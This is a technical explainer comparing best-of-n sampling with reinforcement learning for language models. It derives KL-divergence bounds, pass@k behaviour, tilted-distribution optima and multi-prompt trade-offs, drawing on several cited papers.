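# Best-of-n sampling as a bound on the selection that reinforcement learning supplies

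## Why compare reinforcement learning with picking the best of n samples?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program draws n answers to the same question, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of scores to change the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods start from answers that the model already produces with some probability, but best-of-n is much easier to analyse, so researchers compare reinforcement learning against it. If they know how much n draws can improve a model's output, they may be able to tell how much of the gain from a training run comes from this kind of selection, and whether any of it comes from something else.

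### Answers, rewards and two ways to use them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers for any prompt, and a model seen this way is called a policy. The base model, or base policy, is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied. It may already have had some fine-tuning after pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used raw pretrained models as the base for mathematics, but for code and image tasks it used models that had already had some fine-tuning.

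A reward is a number that rates an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model produces this number after training on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the number comes from an automatic check and is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. When the task is to sum all primes below 20, a program extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with 77. When the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a program runs the model's code on inputs whose outputs are known. The mathematics check covers only the final number, so an answer with faulty working also passes if it reaches 77. The success rate p is the probability that a single answer from the base model to a given prompt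 passes the check.

Best-of-n applies the reward when the model answers a question. Rejection sampling, a close relative, draws answers until one passes, or keeps only the passing answers from a batch, often to use them as training data. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, as Lambert stresses, so drawing a hundred answers per question takes a hundred times the computation for as long as the model is in use. Reinforcement learning does its extra sampling during training, and if the training works, one draw per question is enough afterwards.

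### One training step

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the current model answers one question 8 times, and 2 of the answers pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for a passing answer and −0.25 for a failing one. (GRPO in its original form also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which here gives about +1.73 and −0.58.) The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the passing answers a little more likely in the contexts where they appeared, and those of the failing answers a little less likely. Each answer's contribution to the adjustment is proportional to its advantage. A clipping rule removes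 a token's contribution once an update has moved its probability far enough in the intended direction. The updated model then answers another batch of questions, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question.

If all 8 answers fail, each one's reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. The same holds if all 8 pass. Lambert reports that many teams therefore filter their training problems beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. For a behaviour with a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time, so the reward has no effect in about twelve groups out of thirteen. At a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

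### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of the distance between a trained policy and its base is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. One draws answers from the new policy, takes for each the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its base probability, and averages:

KL(new ‖ base) = average, over answers y drawn from the new policy, of log [ new(y) / base(y) ].

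The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A policy that discards half of the base model's probability and keeps the other half in its original proportions has moved by exactly one bit.

Take a question that the base model gets right 1% of the time, and lump all its answers into two outcomes, pass and fail. Suppose the trained policy passes 90% of the time. The KL between the two-outcome distributions is

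0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats,

or about 5.5 bits. A policy that always passes has moved by ln(100) ≈ 4.61 nats, or 6.6 bits. These are minimum figures, because lumping answers together hides some movement. A policy that also changes which of the correct answers it prefers has a higher KL over full answers. The filtered model, which is the base model restricted to passing answers with their relative probabilities unchanged, meets the minimum exactly, at log(1/p) nats.

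*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that raising an outcome's probability from a small value ε to V takes about V × log(1/ε) nats. For the example above, this gives 4.14 nats, which is a third of a nat too high. The error never exceeds about 0.7 nats, however small ε is, so it matters less for rarer outcomes.

KL is averaged over the new policy's answers, so it increases fairly little when the new policy drops things that the base model used to do, and much more when it adds things that the base model hardly ever did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that the KL is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an answer whose base probability is exactly zero.

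Practitioners have their own reasons to track the KL. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat a small KL as a sign that training has largely preserved the base model's other abilities. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL on a new task closely tracked the loss of performance on old tasks (R² = 0.96). Many training recipes therefore maximise reward minus β times KL, where the constant β sets how heavily the KL is penalised. Many recent recipes for reasoning models have dropped this penalty, but one can still measure the KL of the trained model.

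### The idea under examination

The two-outcome arithmetic suggests that training must supply about log(1/p) nats of selection to make a behaviour with base probability p typical. By a standard formula, taking the best of n draws supplies log n − (n−1)/n nats, so the two quantities roughly match when n is around 1/p. At a success rate of 1%, the best of 100 draws passes 63% of the time and the best of 300 draws passes 95% of the time.

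The logarithmic scale makes rare behaviours look easier to reach than they are. A one-in-a-million behaviour is 13.8 nats away, only three times as far as a one-in-a-hundred behaviour, but it takes roughly a million draws to reach by plain sampling, compared with roughly a hundred. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats.

For a single problem, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers passes, which is 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the probability that a single answer passes. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of these values, so pass@1 is the average success rate of a single answer. With a perfect scorer, best-of-n succeeds exactly when at least one of its n answers passes, so its success rate is pass@n. If the scorer makes mistakes, best-of-n can do worse, because it may choose a wrong answer over a correct one.

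A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. Suppose one model solves the first of two test problems half of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@100 is about 82%. Another model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 45% but its pass@100 is only 50%. The dispute over "sharpening" is about whether RLVR mostly turns models of the first sort into models of the second, by moving probability toward answers the base model already gives without adding new ones.

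If training is a form of selection, its success should depend on how often the base model succeeds and how many attempts the run samples. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in a setting where they could know the base probabilities exactly. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text-puzzle games they had created. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the games showed this switch from key to hammer, then applied reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. With four or eight times the training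 budget, however, 15 of 20 runs learned it at 1 in 232.

The best predictor of a run's success was the expected number of groups, over the whole run, in which at least one attempt would make the switch and win. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor: 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 taught the switch in 9 of 10 runs, but the same number in groups of 256 did so in only 1 of 10, because a second success within a group adds little to the first. The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, and the puzzles essentially required one skill, so the threshold of 35 is unlikely to apply elsewhere. The more interesting result is that one can predict a run's success from the base model at all, as the selection view would lead one to expect.

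### Three meanings of "bound"

People who call best-of-n, or the base model, a bound on reinforcement learning may be making any of three claims. These have different answers, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

That n draws can move the output distribution only so far is a mathematical claim about best-of-n alone. To apply it to training, one has to decide what counts as a draw. Each standard run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made 102,400 attempts, and the logarithm of that is 11.5 nats. But the attempts were spread over many problems and 200 updates, and after the first update they no longer came from the base model. It isn't obvious that such a run supplies the selection of one enormous best-of-n, or of a series of small ones.

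Another claim, about efficiency, is that no policy earns more reward than best-of-n at the same KL. On a chart of average reward against KL, best-of-n traces a rising curve as n grows, and every trained policy would lie on or below it. Beirami and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which best-of-n gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works out the KL between the best-of-n distribution and the exact optimum of the penalised problem. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't limit how far a policy can move in KL. A trained policy could be less efficient than best-of-n at every point and still reach a higher reward than best-of-n would at any practical n, by moving further.

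The boldest claim is that reinforcement learning cannot produce anything the base model does not already sample. Yue and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the reasoning abilities of current RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Taken literally, the claim excludes almost nothing because, as Wahi points out, a standard language model gives some positive probability to every finite string of tokens unless the decoding procedure rules it out. The claim can therefore be tested only for a stated number of samples. Yue and colleagues also concede that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they rest their case on budgets such as 128 or 1,024 samples.

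The claim also has to specify whether the model must already have sampled a particular action or only a more general skill. In one run of the puzzle experiment, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try the other tool after the default fails. This run is a counterexample if the claim is about particular actions, but it fits a claim about skills, because the model had succeeded with this skill many times on other rules.

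## How far does best-of-n move the model from its base distribution?

Best-of-n uses the rewards only to rank the answers, so any change that preserves their order, such as doubling every reward, leaves the same answer on top. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) mentions this property. One can therefore calculate how far best-of-n moves a model without knowing what the reward measures or which model it is, assuming that no two answers have the same reward and no single answer has more than a tiny probability.

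### Deriving the formula

Each answer has a quantile u, the probability that a fresh answer from the base model scores no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base model's answers. Under the two assumptions, the quantile of a random base answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest quantile. That quantile is below some level t only if all n draws are below t, which happens with probability t^n. The derivative of t^n gives the density of the returned quantile, n·t^(n−1). Dividing by the base density of 1 gives the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an answer at quantile u:

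new(y) / base(y) = n·u^(n−1).

With n = 4, the very best answers become 4 times as likely. The median answer becomes half as likely, and an answer at u = 0.25 becomes one-sixteenth as likely. An answer at about u = 0.63 stays equally likely.

The KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n−1) × (average of log u).

To find the average of log u, take any positive number s. Log u is below −s only if all n draws have quantiles below e^(−s), and the probability of that is e^(−ns). A quantity that exceeds s with probability e^(−ns) has an average of 1/n, so −log u averages 1/n and log u averages −1/n. Substituting gives

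KL = log n − (n−1)/n nats.

| n | log n − (n−1)/n (nats) | The same in bits | log n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 2.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 6.56 | 5.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 11.00 |

*Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), an OpenAI blog post by Hilton and Gao, explains why log n is the natural first guess. Best-of-n roughly keeps the top 1/n of the distribution, and keeping exactly that part would move the model by log n nats. But for large n, there is a 37% chance that none of the n draws falls in the top 1/n, in which case best-of-n returns a lower-ranked one. The model therefore moves almost one nat less than log n.

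The last row of the table comes from the same post. Reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization had typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to decline, and best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports one best-of-n experiment of that size, but drawing so many samples is impractical for answering ordinary questions.

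### From an equality to an upper bound

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, without a derivation. They needed it to compare best-of-n with summarization models they had trained by reinforcement learning. Later papers treated it as exact, and Gao and colleagues used it to place their best-of-n results on the KL axis. OpenAI also called it exact, provided that the base distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single answer has a positive probability. No language model meets that condition, so for language models the formula can only be an approximation. It wasn't obvious how close the approximation was or in which direction it erred.

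Beirami and colleagues proved that the true KL is never above the formula. Their argument is easiest to see on a line from 0 to 1, where each answer has an interval as long as its base probability and the intervals are ordered from lowest reward to highest. One draw from the base model is a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n points. If an answer's interval runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that answer with probability b^n − a^n.

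The derivation above followed the rightmost point, which tends to lie toward the right-hand end of its interval. But all the points in an interval stand for the same answer, so the point's position within the interval doesn't affect the model's output. The formula counts this movement within the interval and the true KL does not, so the formula gives a value that is too high, and the error grows with the length of the intervals.

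The proof assumes a finite number of possible answers, each with a different reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound in a different way, without either assumption. Mroueh first calculated the KL between the largest of n exponential random variables and a single one, which equals the formula exactly. He then showed that applying the same transformation to both gives the rewards and answers of any model, and such a transformation never increases the KL. The bound therefore also covers rewards with ties, including pass/fail checks. More recent theoretical papers, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), state the formula as an inequality.

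The formula's error can grow without limit. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, heads and tails, each with probability 1/2, and heads earns the higher reward. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n draws are tails, which has probability 1/2^n. At n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. By n = 16, best-of-n almost always returns heads, and the true KL is about 0.69 nats (one bit), the maximum possible here. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

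### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the gap in nats is also at most four times the expected number of identical pairs among the draws. The formula is therefore reliable as long as the n draws are almost certain to be all different.

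At n = 64 and δ = 1 in a million, the gap is at most 0.008 nats. If δ is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is useless, because it allows a gap of 8 nats when the formula gives only 3.17. Long answers usually meet the condition easily. If a model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer's probability is about 10^(−23). But long answers don't help if the rewards have ties. Under a pass/fail check with success rate p, the KL can't exceed log(1/p), no matter how improbable each answer is.

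The formula overestimates the KL when the base model already has a fairly high probability ε of giving the top-scoring answer. Once nε is well above 1, best-of-n returns that answer almost every time and the KL levels off at log(1/ε). The formula keeps growing with n, and the gap approaches log(nε) − 1, which is 5.2 nats for the coin at n = 1,000.

The true KL can also level off and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with five possible answers, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. With 100 draws, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best answer. The true KL is then about 1.41 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. Extra draws make little difference until n is in the thousands, when the best answer begins to turn up regularly and the KL climbs toward log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Over the flat stretch, judging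 the amount of selection by n alone would greatly overestimate it.

### Estimating the true value

Calculating the KL exactly requires the reward and the probability of every possible answer, which is out of the question for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues therefore proposed an estimate that uses only the base probability of the answer that best-of-n has just returned. Call this probability ε_n, and let q = (1−ε_n)^n be the chance that an answer with this probability fails to appear in n draws. The estimate is

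(1−q)·log[(1−q)/ε_n] + q·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε_n) − (n−1)/n].

This estimate would equal the true KL if the returned answer were the best one possible and every other answer had negligible probability. For very small ε_n, the estimate agrees with the formula. When n times ε_n is large, it is close to log(1/ε_n), where the true KL levels off. For the coin at n = 4, it gives 0.50 nats, between the true 0.46 and the formula's 0.64.

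Best-of-n returns different answers on different runs, so the estimate varies and has to be averaged over several runs. It can vary widely when a rare, high-scoring answer turns up in only some of them. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that its average never falls below the true KL. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases agree with this.

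They also tried the estimate on a real model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They picked four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. One was "What is the capital of France?" and another asked for three tips for staying healthy. The formula was already loose at around n = 20 on two of the four prompts, including the question about France. The estimate stayed close to a tighter upper bound, which they computed from the probability of the best answer among 100 samples.

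Four hand-picked prompts can't show how often this happens. The reward also made finding a gap more likely, because it was the model's own log-probability of the answer, so the top-scoring answer was always the most probable one. But a second set of runs, with a reward for short answers, gave similar results. It seems safe to conclude that the formula can be badly off for short factual questions at values of n that people use.

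The formula overstates the KL of best-of-n, so a chart that uses it understates how much reward best-of-n earns for a given KL. If a policy trained with reinforcement learning falls below the best-of-n curve on such a chart, correcting the error can only widen the gap, but if the policy lies slightly above the curve, the correction might reverse the order.

### Win rates and other measures of distance

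A common measure of the improvement is the win rate, the probability that an answer from the new policy scores higher than an answer from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. Comparing best-of-n with the base model takes n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper limit in general. In the coin example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the base model returns heads half of the time, and best-of-n can then at most tie.

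The limit on the win rate is 80% at n = 4, 98.5% at n = 64 and 99.9% at n = 1,000. Going from 64 draws to 1,000 adds 2.7 nats of KL but only 1.4 percentage points of win rate, which is why Beirami and colleagues see little reason to go beyond n = 1,000. But the win rate measures only how often the new answer scores higher. If the reward has a long upper tail, the average reward may still be rising noticeably when the win rate has almost stopped. The win rate is also based on the same reward used to select the answer, so a high win rate doesn't show that people would prefer the result.

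Mroueh's method gives similar upper bounds for other measures of distance. One is the KL in the opposite direction, which averages the log-ratio of base probability to new probability over answers from the base model. Its upper bound is n − 1 − log n. At n = 64, this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction. Best-of-64 returns an answer from the lower half of the ranking with probability 1/2^64, so it almost never produces answers that make up half of the base model's output. A small KL in the usual direction is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept the base model's variety.

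### A ceiling for every way of choosing among n draws

Picking the highest reward is only one way to choose among n draws, and another might move the model further. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, define a selection rule as any method, random or not, that returns one of the n draws. The method could be a reward model, a panel of experts or a program that already has the solution. Whatever the method, it can return an answer y only if y is among the draws. The chance that any one draw is y equals base(y), so the chance that y appears at least once is at most n times that. Therefore

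new(y) ≤ n × base(y) for every answer y.

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. The KL divergence from the base distribution is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it can't exceed log n. When there are no ties and each answer has a small probability, the KL is (n−1)/n below this limit, a gap of less than one nat.

If the n draws are independent, no selection rule can move the model further from its base distribution than a KL of log n − (n−1)/n. Take any set of answers with a combined base probability of s. A rule can return an answer from the set only if at least one draw falls in it, which has probability 1 − (1−s)^n. When there are no ties and answer probabilities are tiny, best-of-n reaches this maximum for every set of top-ranked answers, so no other rule can concentrate more probability on an equally small part of the base distribution. Because the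 KL is the average of a convex function of the probability ratio, concentrating more probability in this way raises the KL, and best-of-n therefore achieves the highest KL possible with independent draws. The simpler ceiling of log n doesn't require independence. Taking one draw from each successive nth of the ranking and keeping the top one would move the model by exactly log n.

Favouring high rewards less sharply keeps the model closer to its base distribution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* studies soft best-of-N, which chooses among the N draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log[N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−s))], where s is the largest possible reward multiplied by a parameter that sets how sharply the rule favours high rewards. This limit is 1.90 nats at s = 2 and N = 64. It falls to zero as s does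 and approaches log N as s grows.

The same argument applies when the choice to stop drawing depends on the samples so far, as in rejection sampling, with the average number of draws in place of n.

For this bound to hold, the rule must return one of the draws whole. In blockwise best-of-n, a program generates an answer a few tokens at a time, drawing n versions of each block and keeping the best before moving to the next. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL can then reach the formula's value multiplied by the average number of blocks. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the limit is 6.4 nats, higher than the formula gives for the best of 1,000 whole answers. The program generates only about as much text as four whole answers, but selecting among four whole answers allows at most 1.39 nats. The finished answer may not have appeared in any whole draw, because the program assembled it from the best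 blocks.

No selection among n draws from the base model can produce a policy whose KL is above log n, but a KL below log n doesn't show that n draws would be enough. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer one time in a billion, and a new policy gives it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL is about 1.75 nats, slightly less than the 1.84 nats that the formula gives for best-of-16. But 16 draws can raise the answer's probability to at most 16 in a billion, and reaching 10% takes at least 100 million draws.

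Block and Polyanskiy work out how many draws a selection rule needs, in the worst case, to imitate a target distribution closely enough that no event's probability is off by more than ε. If only the KL is known, a number of draws that grows roughly as e^(KL/ε) is enough to guarantee success, and some targets need about that many. A policy's KL therefore gives a minimum of e^KL for the number of base-model draws that could have produced it, but the policy can require many orders of magnitude more.

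## Can any policy beat best-of-n at the same KL in theory?

With one prompt and a pass/fail reward, no policy passes more often than best-of-n at the same KL. A trained policy can match best-of-n's pass rate at that KL only by giving every answer the same probability as best-of-n does. With several prompts of unequal difficulty, another policy can do slightly better than best-of-n with a fixed n. With graded rewards, best-of-n usually falls slightly short of the optimum, though in small examples the gap can be large.

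### One prompt and a pass/fail check

If the base model passes with probability p, best-of-n succeeds with probability P = 1 − (1−p)^n, which is the base model's pass@n. Several draws will often tie for the top score. If the program breaks ties at random, or takes the earliest, the passing answer it returns is a random sample from the base model's passing answers. A correct answer that the base model gives twice as often as another is therefore still twice as likely. The same holds for wrong answers when all n draws fail. Best-of-n therefore changes only the balance between passing and failing.

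Now take any other policy with the same success rate P. Its probability of a passing answer y is P times its probability of y given a pass. The base model's probability of y is p times the corresponding conditional probability. The log-ratio therefore splits in two:

log[new(y) / base(y)] = log(P/p) + log[new(y | pass) / base(y | pass)].

Failing answers split in the same way, with 1−P and 1−p in place of P and p. Averaging over the new policy's answers gives the chain rule for KL:

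KL(new ‖ base) = P·log(P/p) + (1−P)·log[(1−P)/(1−p)] + P·KL_pass + (1−P)·KL_fail.

The terms that contain only P and p are the two-outcome KL, which depends on how often the policy passes. KL_pass measures how much the policy has changed the relative probabilities of the correct answers, and KL_fail does the same for the wrong ones. Both are KL divergences, so neither can be negative, and each is zero only if those relative probabilities are unchanged. Both are zero for best-of-n, so it has the lowest KL possible at its success rate.

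The two-outcome KL rises with P once P is above p, so no policy with the same KL as best-of-n can pass more often. Whole values of n give only separate points on this curve, but a program can reach the points between them by choosing at random between n and n + 1 draws, since this also preserves the relative probabilities.

For a question with p = 1%, the numbers are as follows.

| n | Success rate | True KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n (nats) |
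|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.63 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.27 | 3.62 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 4.18 | 4.71 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 4.60 | 5.91 |

At n = 100, the true KL is 0.634 × ln(63.4) + 0.366 × ln(0.366/0.99), or 2.27 nats. The formula gives 3.62 nats because it ignores ties. Before n reaches 300, it exceeds the true KL's upper limit of log(1/p), or 4.61 nats.

Reshuffling can add a lot of KL. Suppose the question has ten equally likely correct answers, and a trained policy also passes 63.4% of the time but always with the same one of the ten. KL_pass is then ln(10), which adds 0.634 × 2.30 = 1.46 nats and brings the total to 3.73. At that KL, best-of-n with n = 216 passes about 88.6% of the time. Training that collapses the policy onto a few correct answers therefore puts it below the best-of-n curve, even if it never lowers the pass rate.

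The proof applies to passing the check, and a faulty check can make best-of-n inefficient at producing correct answers. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass anyway. As n grows, best-of-n approaches a policy that is correct half of the time, at a KL of ln(50), or 3.91 nats. A policy that gave correct answers half of the time and otherwise behaved like the base model would need only 1.61 nats. But no selection rule could find that policy using this check, because it accepts the correct answers and these wrong ones alike.

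### The optimum that KL-penalised training aims at

The objective of average reward minus β times KL has an exact solution with a simple form, known as the tilted distribution:

tilted(y) = base(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β makes the tilt strong. To see why this is the solution, take any policy and work out its KL from the tilted distribution instead of from the base model. After rearranging, one gets

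average reward − β·KL(new ‖ base) = β·log Z − β·KL(new ‖ tilted).

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy, and the last term lowers the total unless the policy is the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution is therefore the only policy that maximizes the total. No other policy with the same KL as the tilted distribution can earn a higher average reward, because its total would then be higher too.

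Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to pass/fail rewards. Tilting multiplies the probability of only the passing answers by e^(1/β) before renormalizing, so the relative probabilities within each class stay the same. The odds of success, P/(1−P), increase by the same factor.

On a single pass/fail prompt, best-of-n is itself a tilted distribution. With a base success rate of p = 1% and n = 100, it raises the odds of success from 1 to 99 to about 1.73 to 1, a factor of 171, which corresponds to β = 0.194. KL-penalised training with this β has the same target distribution as sampling the best of 100. But the correspondence holds only for this prompt. On a question the base model gets right half the time, the same β corresponds to an n of about 7.4.

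Because of this dependence on p, Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. For a 90% success rate, β should be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. The calculation requires an estimate of p, which one can get by running the check on a batch of base-model answers.

As β shrinks toward zero, the success rate approaches 100% and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing. Of all policies that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. But when β is exactly zero, every policy that always passes gets the maximum reward of 1, even one that repeats a single correct answer. The objective of a recipe without a KL penalty therefore doesn't favour the filtered model, although training might still end up near it.

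### Drawing until an answer passes

The filtered model is the base model conditioned on an answer's reward meeting a threshold. Best-of-n with a finite n only approximates it, because all n draws may miss the threshold. Threshold-based rejection sampling, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, matches it exactly by drawing until an answer meets the threshold. If a single base answer meets the threshold with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. Each answer that meets the threshold becomes 1/w times as likely as under the base model, so the KL is exactly log(1/w).

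With a pass/fail check, w equals p. At p = 1%, the procedure takes 100 draws on average, always passes eventually and has a KL of 4.61 nats. Best-of-100 also takes 100 draws but passes only 63.4% of the time, at a KL of 2.27 nats. Both lie on the optimal curve. Drawing until success passes more often for the same average number of draws because it stops at the first pass and uses the saved draws on unlucky runs. However, the number of draws is unpredictable, and about one run in a hundred needs more than 458.

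Beirami and colleagues also found a way to estimate this KL by counting draws, without knowing any probabilities. If the first acceptable answer comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero when M is 1. Over many runs on the same prompt, this estimate averages exactly log(1/w).

### Why training may miss the optimum

A best-of-n program samples from its distribution exactly, whereas a trained model has to represent the distribution in its weights. Dymetman argues that representing the filtered model may be hard or even impossible for a model that writes one token at a time. To match it, the model must adjust its next-token probabilities at every branching point according to how likely each continuation is to eventually pass the filter. Repeating one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to learn one token at each position.

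Dymetman's toy example has three possible tokens and answers of three tokens each, which gives 27 answers. An answer passes if its last token equals its first, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy's third token can depend only on the second, so it cannot be copied directly from the first. Dymetman optimised the penalised objective with exact gradients for a range of β. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on three answers, each a single token repeated three times. At β = 0.1, 97% was on one answer. The filtered model's KL would be ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05 nats. The published probabilities imply that the collapsed policy's KL is at least about 1.7 nats.

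Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and it is hard to know how closely large language models resemble a model that can't look back two tokens. But gradient ascent still collapsed at small β when he removed this restriction so that the policy could represent the filtered model, so the restriction isn't the only cause of collapse.

### Several prompts at once

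Researchers usually report the success rate and the KL as averages over a set of prompts. Best-of-n with the same n for every prompt is no longer optimal for these averages, even with a perfect pass/fail check. The following calculation shows this for two prompts, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.01.

| | Best-of-4 on both prompts | Odds of success × 9.25 on both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at p = 0.5 | 93.75% | 90.2% |
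| Success rate at p = 0.01 | 3.94% | 8.5% |
| Mean success rate | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| KL at p = 0.5 (nats) | 0.459 | 0.373 |
| KL at p = 0.01 (nats) | 0.025 | 0.111 |
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of success by 15 on the easy prompt, from 1:1 to 15:1, but by only 4.06 on the hard one. The derivative of the two-outcome KL with respect to P is the logarithm of this factor, so at n = 4 an additional percentage point of success adds 0.027 nats on the easy prompt (ln 15 = 2.71) and 0.014 on the hard one (ln 4.06 = 1.40). Giving up a point on the easy prompt therefore allows a gain of nearly two on the hard one at the same mean KL. Such trades raise average success until the two factors are equal, at about 9.25 for this mean KL.

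This is a case of a general result. In Mroueh's formulation, the limit is on the KL averaged over prompts, and the optimal policy tilts the response distribution for every prompt with the same β. For pass/fail rewards, this multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt. KL-penalised training also uses one β for all prompts, so its exact optimum is on the better curve, and a trained policy could in principle beat best-of-n at the same average KL.

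The advantage in this example is only 0.55 percentage points. It grows to about 1.15 points at n = 8 (54.8% against 53.7%) and falls to about 0.75 at n = 16. It also depends on best-of-n using the same n for every prompt. A program could sample exactly from the better policy by taking about 3.4 draws on average for the easy prompt and 8.9 for the hard one, randomising between neighbouring whole numbers. But it would need about 6.2 draws per prompt instead of 4, so the fixed n is the better choice if draws are the scarce resource. If each prompt had its own KL limit, KL could not be shifted between prompts, and the single-prompt result would apply to each of them.

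Using the formula for best-of-n's KL can make a trained policy's advantage look much larger than it is. The formula gives best-of-4 a KL of 0.636 nats, but its true mean KL on these two prompts is 0.242. A policy with a true mean KL of 0.636 could pass about 63% of the time. If a chart used the formula for best-of-n and the true KL for the trained policy, the trained policy could appear to win by up to 14 percentage points, nearly all of which would come from the mismatch in how KL was calculated. Measured reward–KL curves on pass/fail tasks therefore need to use the true KL for both policies.

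### Graded rewards: why best-of-n misses the exact optimum

When rewards have more than two values, best-of-n and tilting generally produce different distributions, because tilting depends on the size of the reward and best-of-n depends only on its rank. As shown in the previous section, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n·u^(n−1) when there are no ties. This factor equals n·e^((n−1)·log u), which has the form of a tilt. Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum for a different reward, log u, with β = 1/(n−1).

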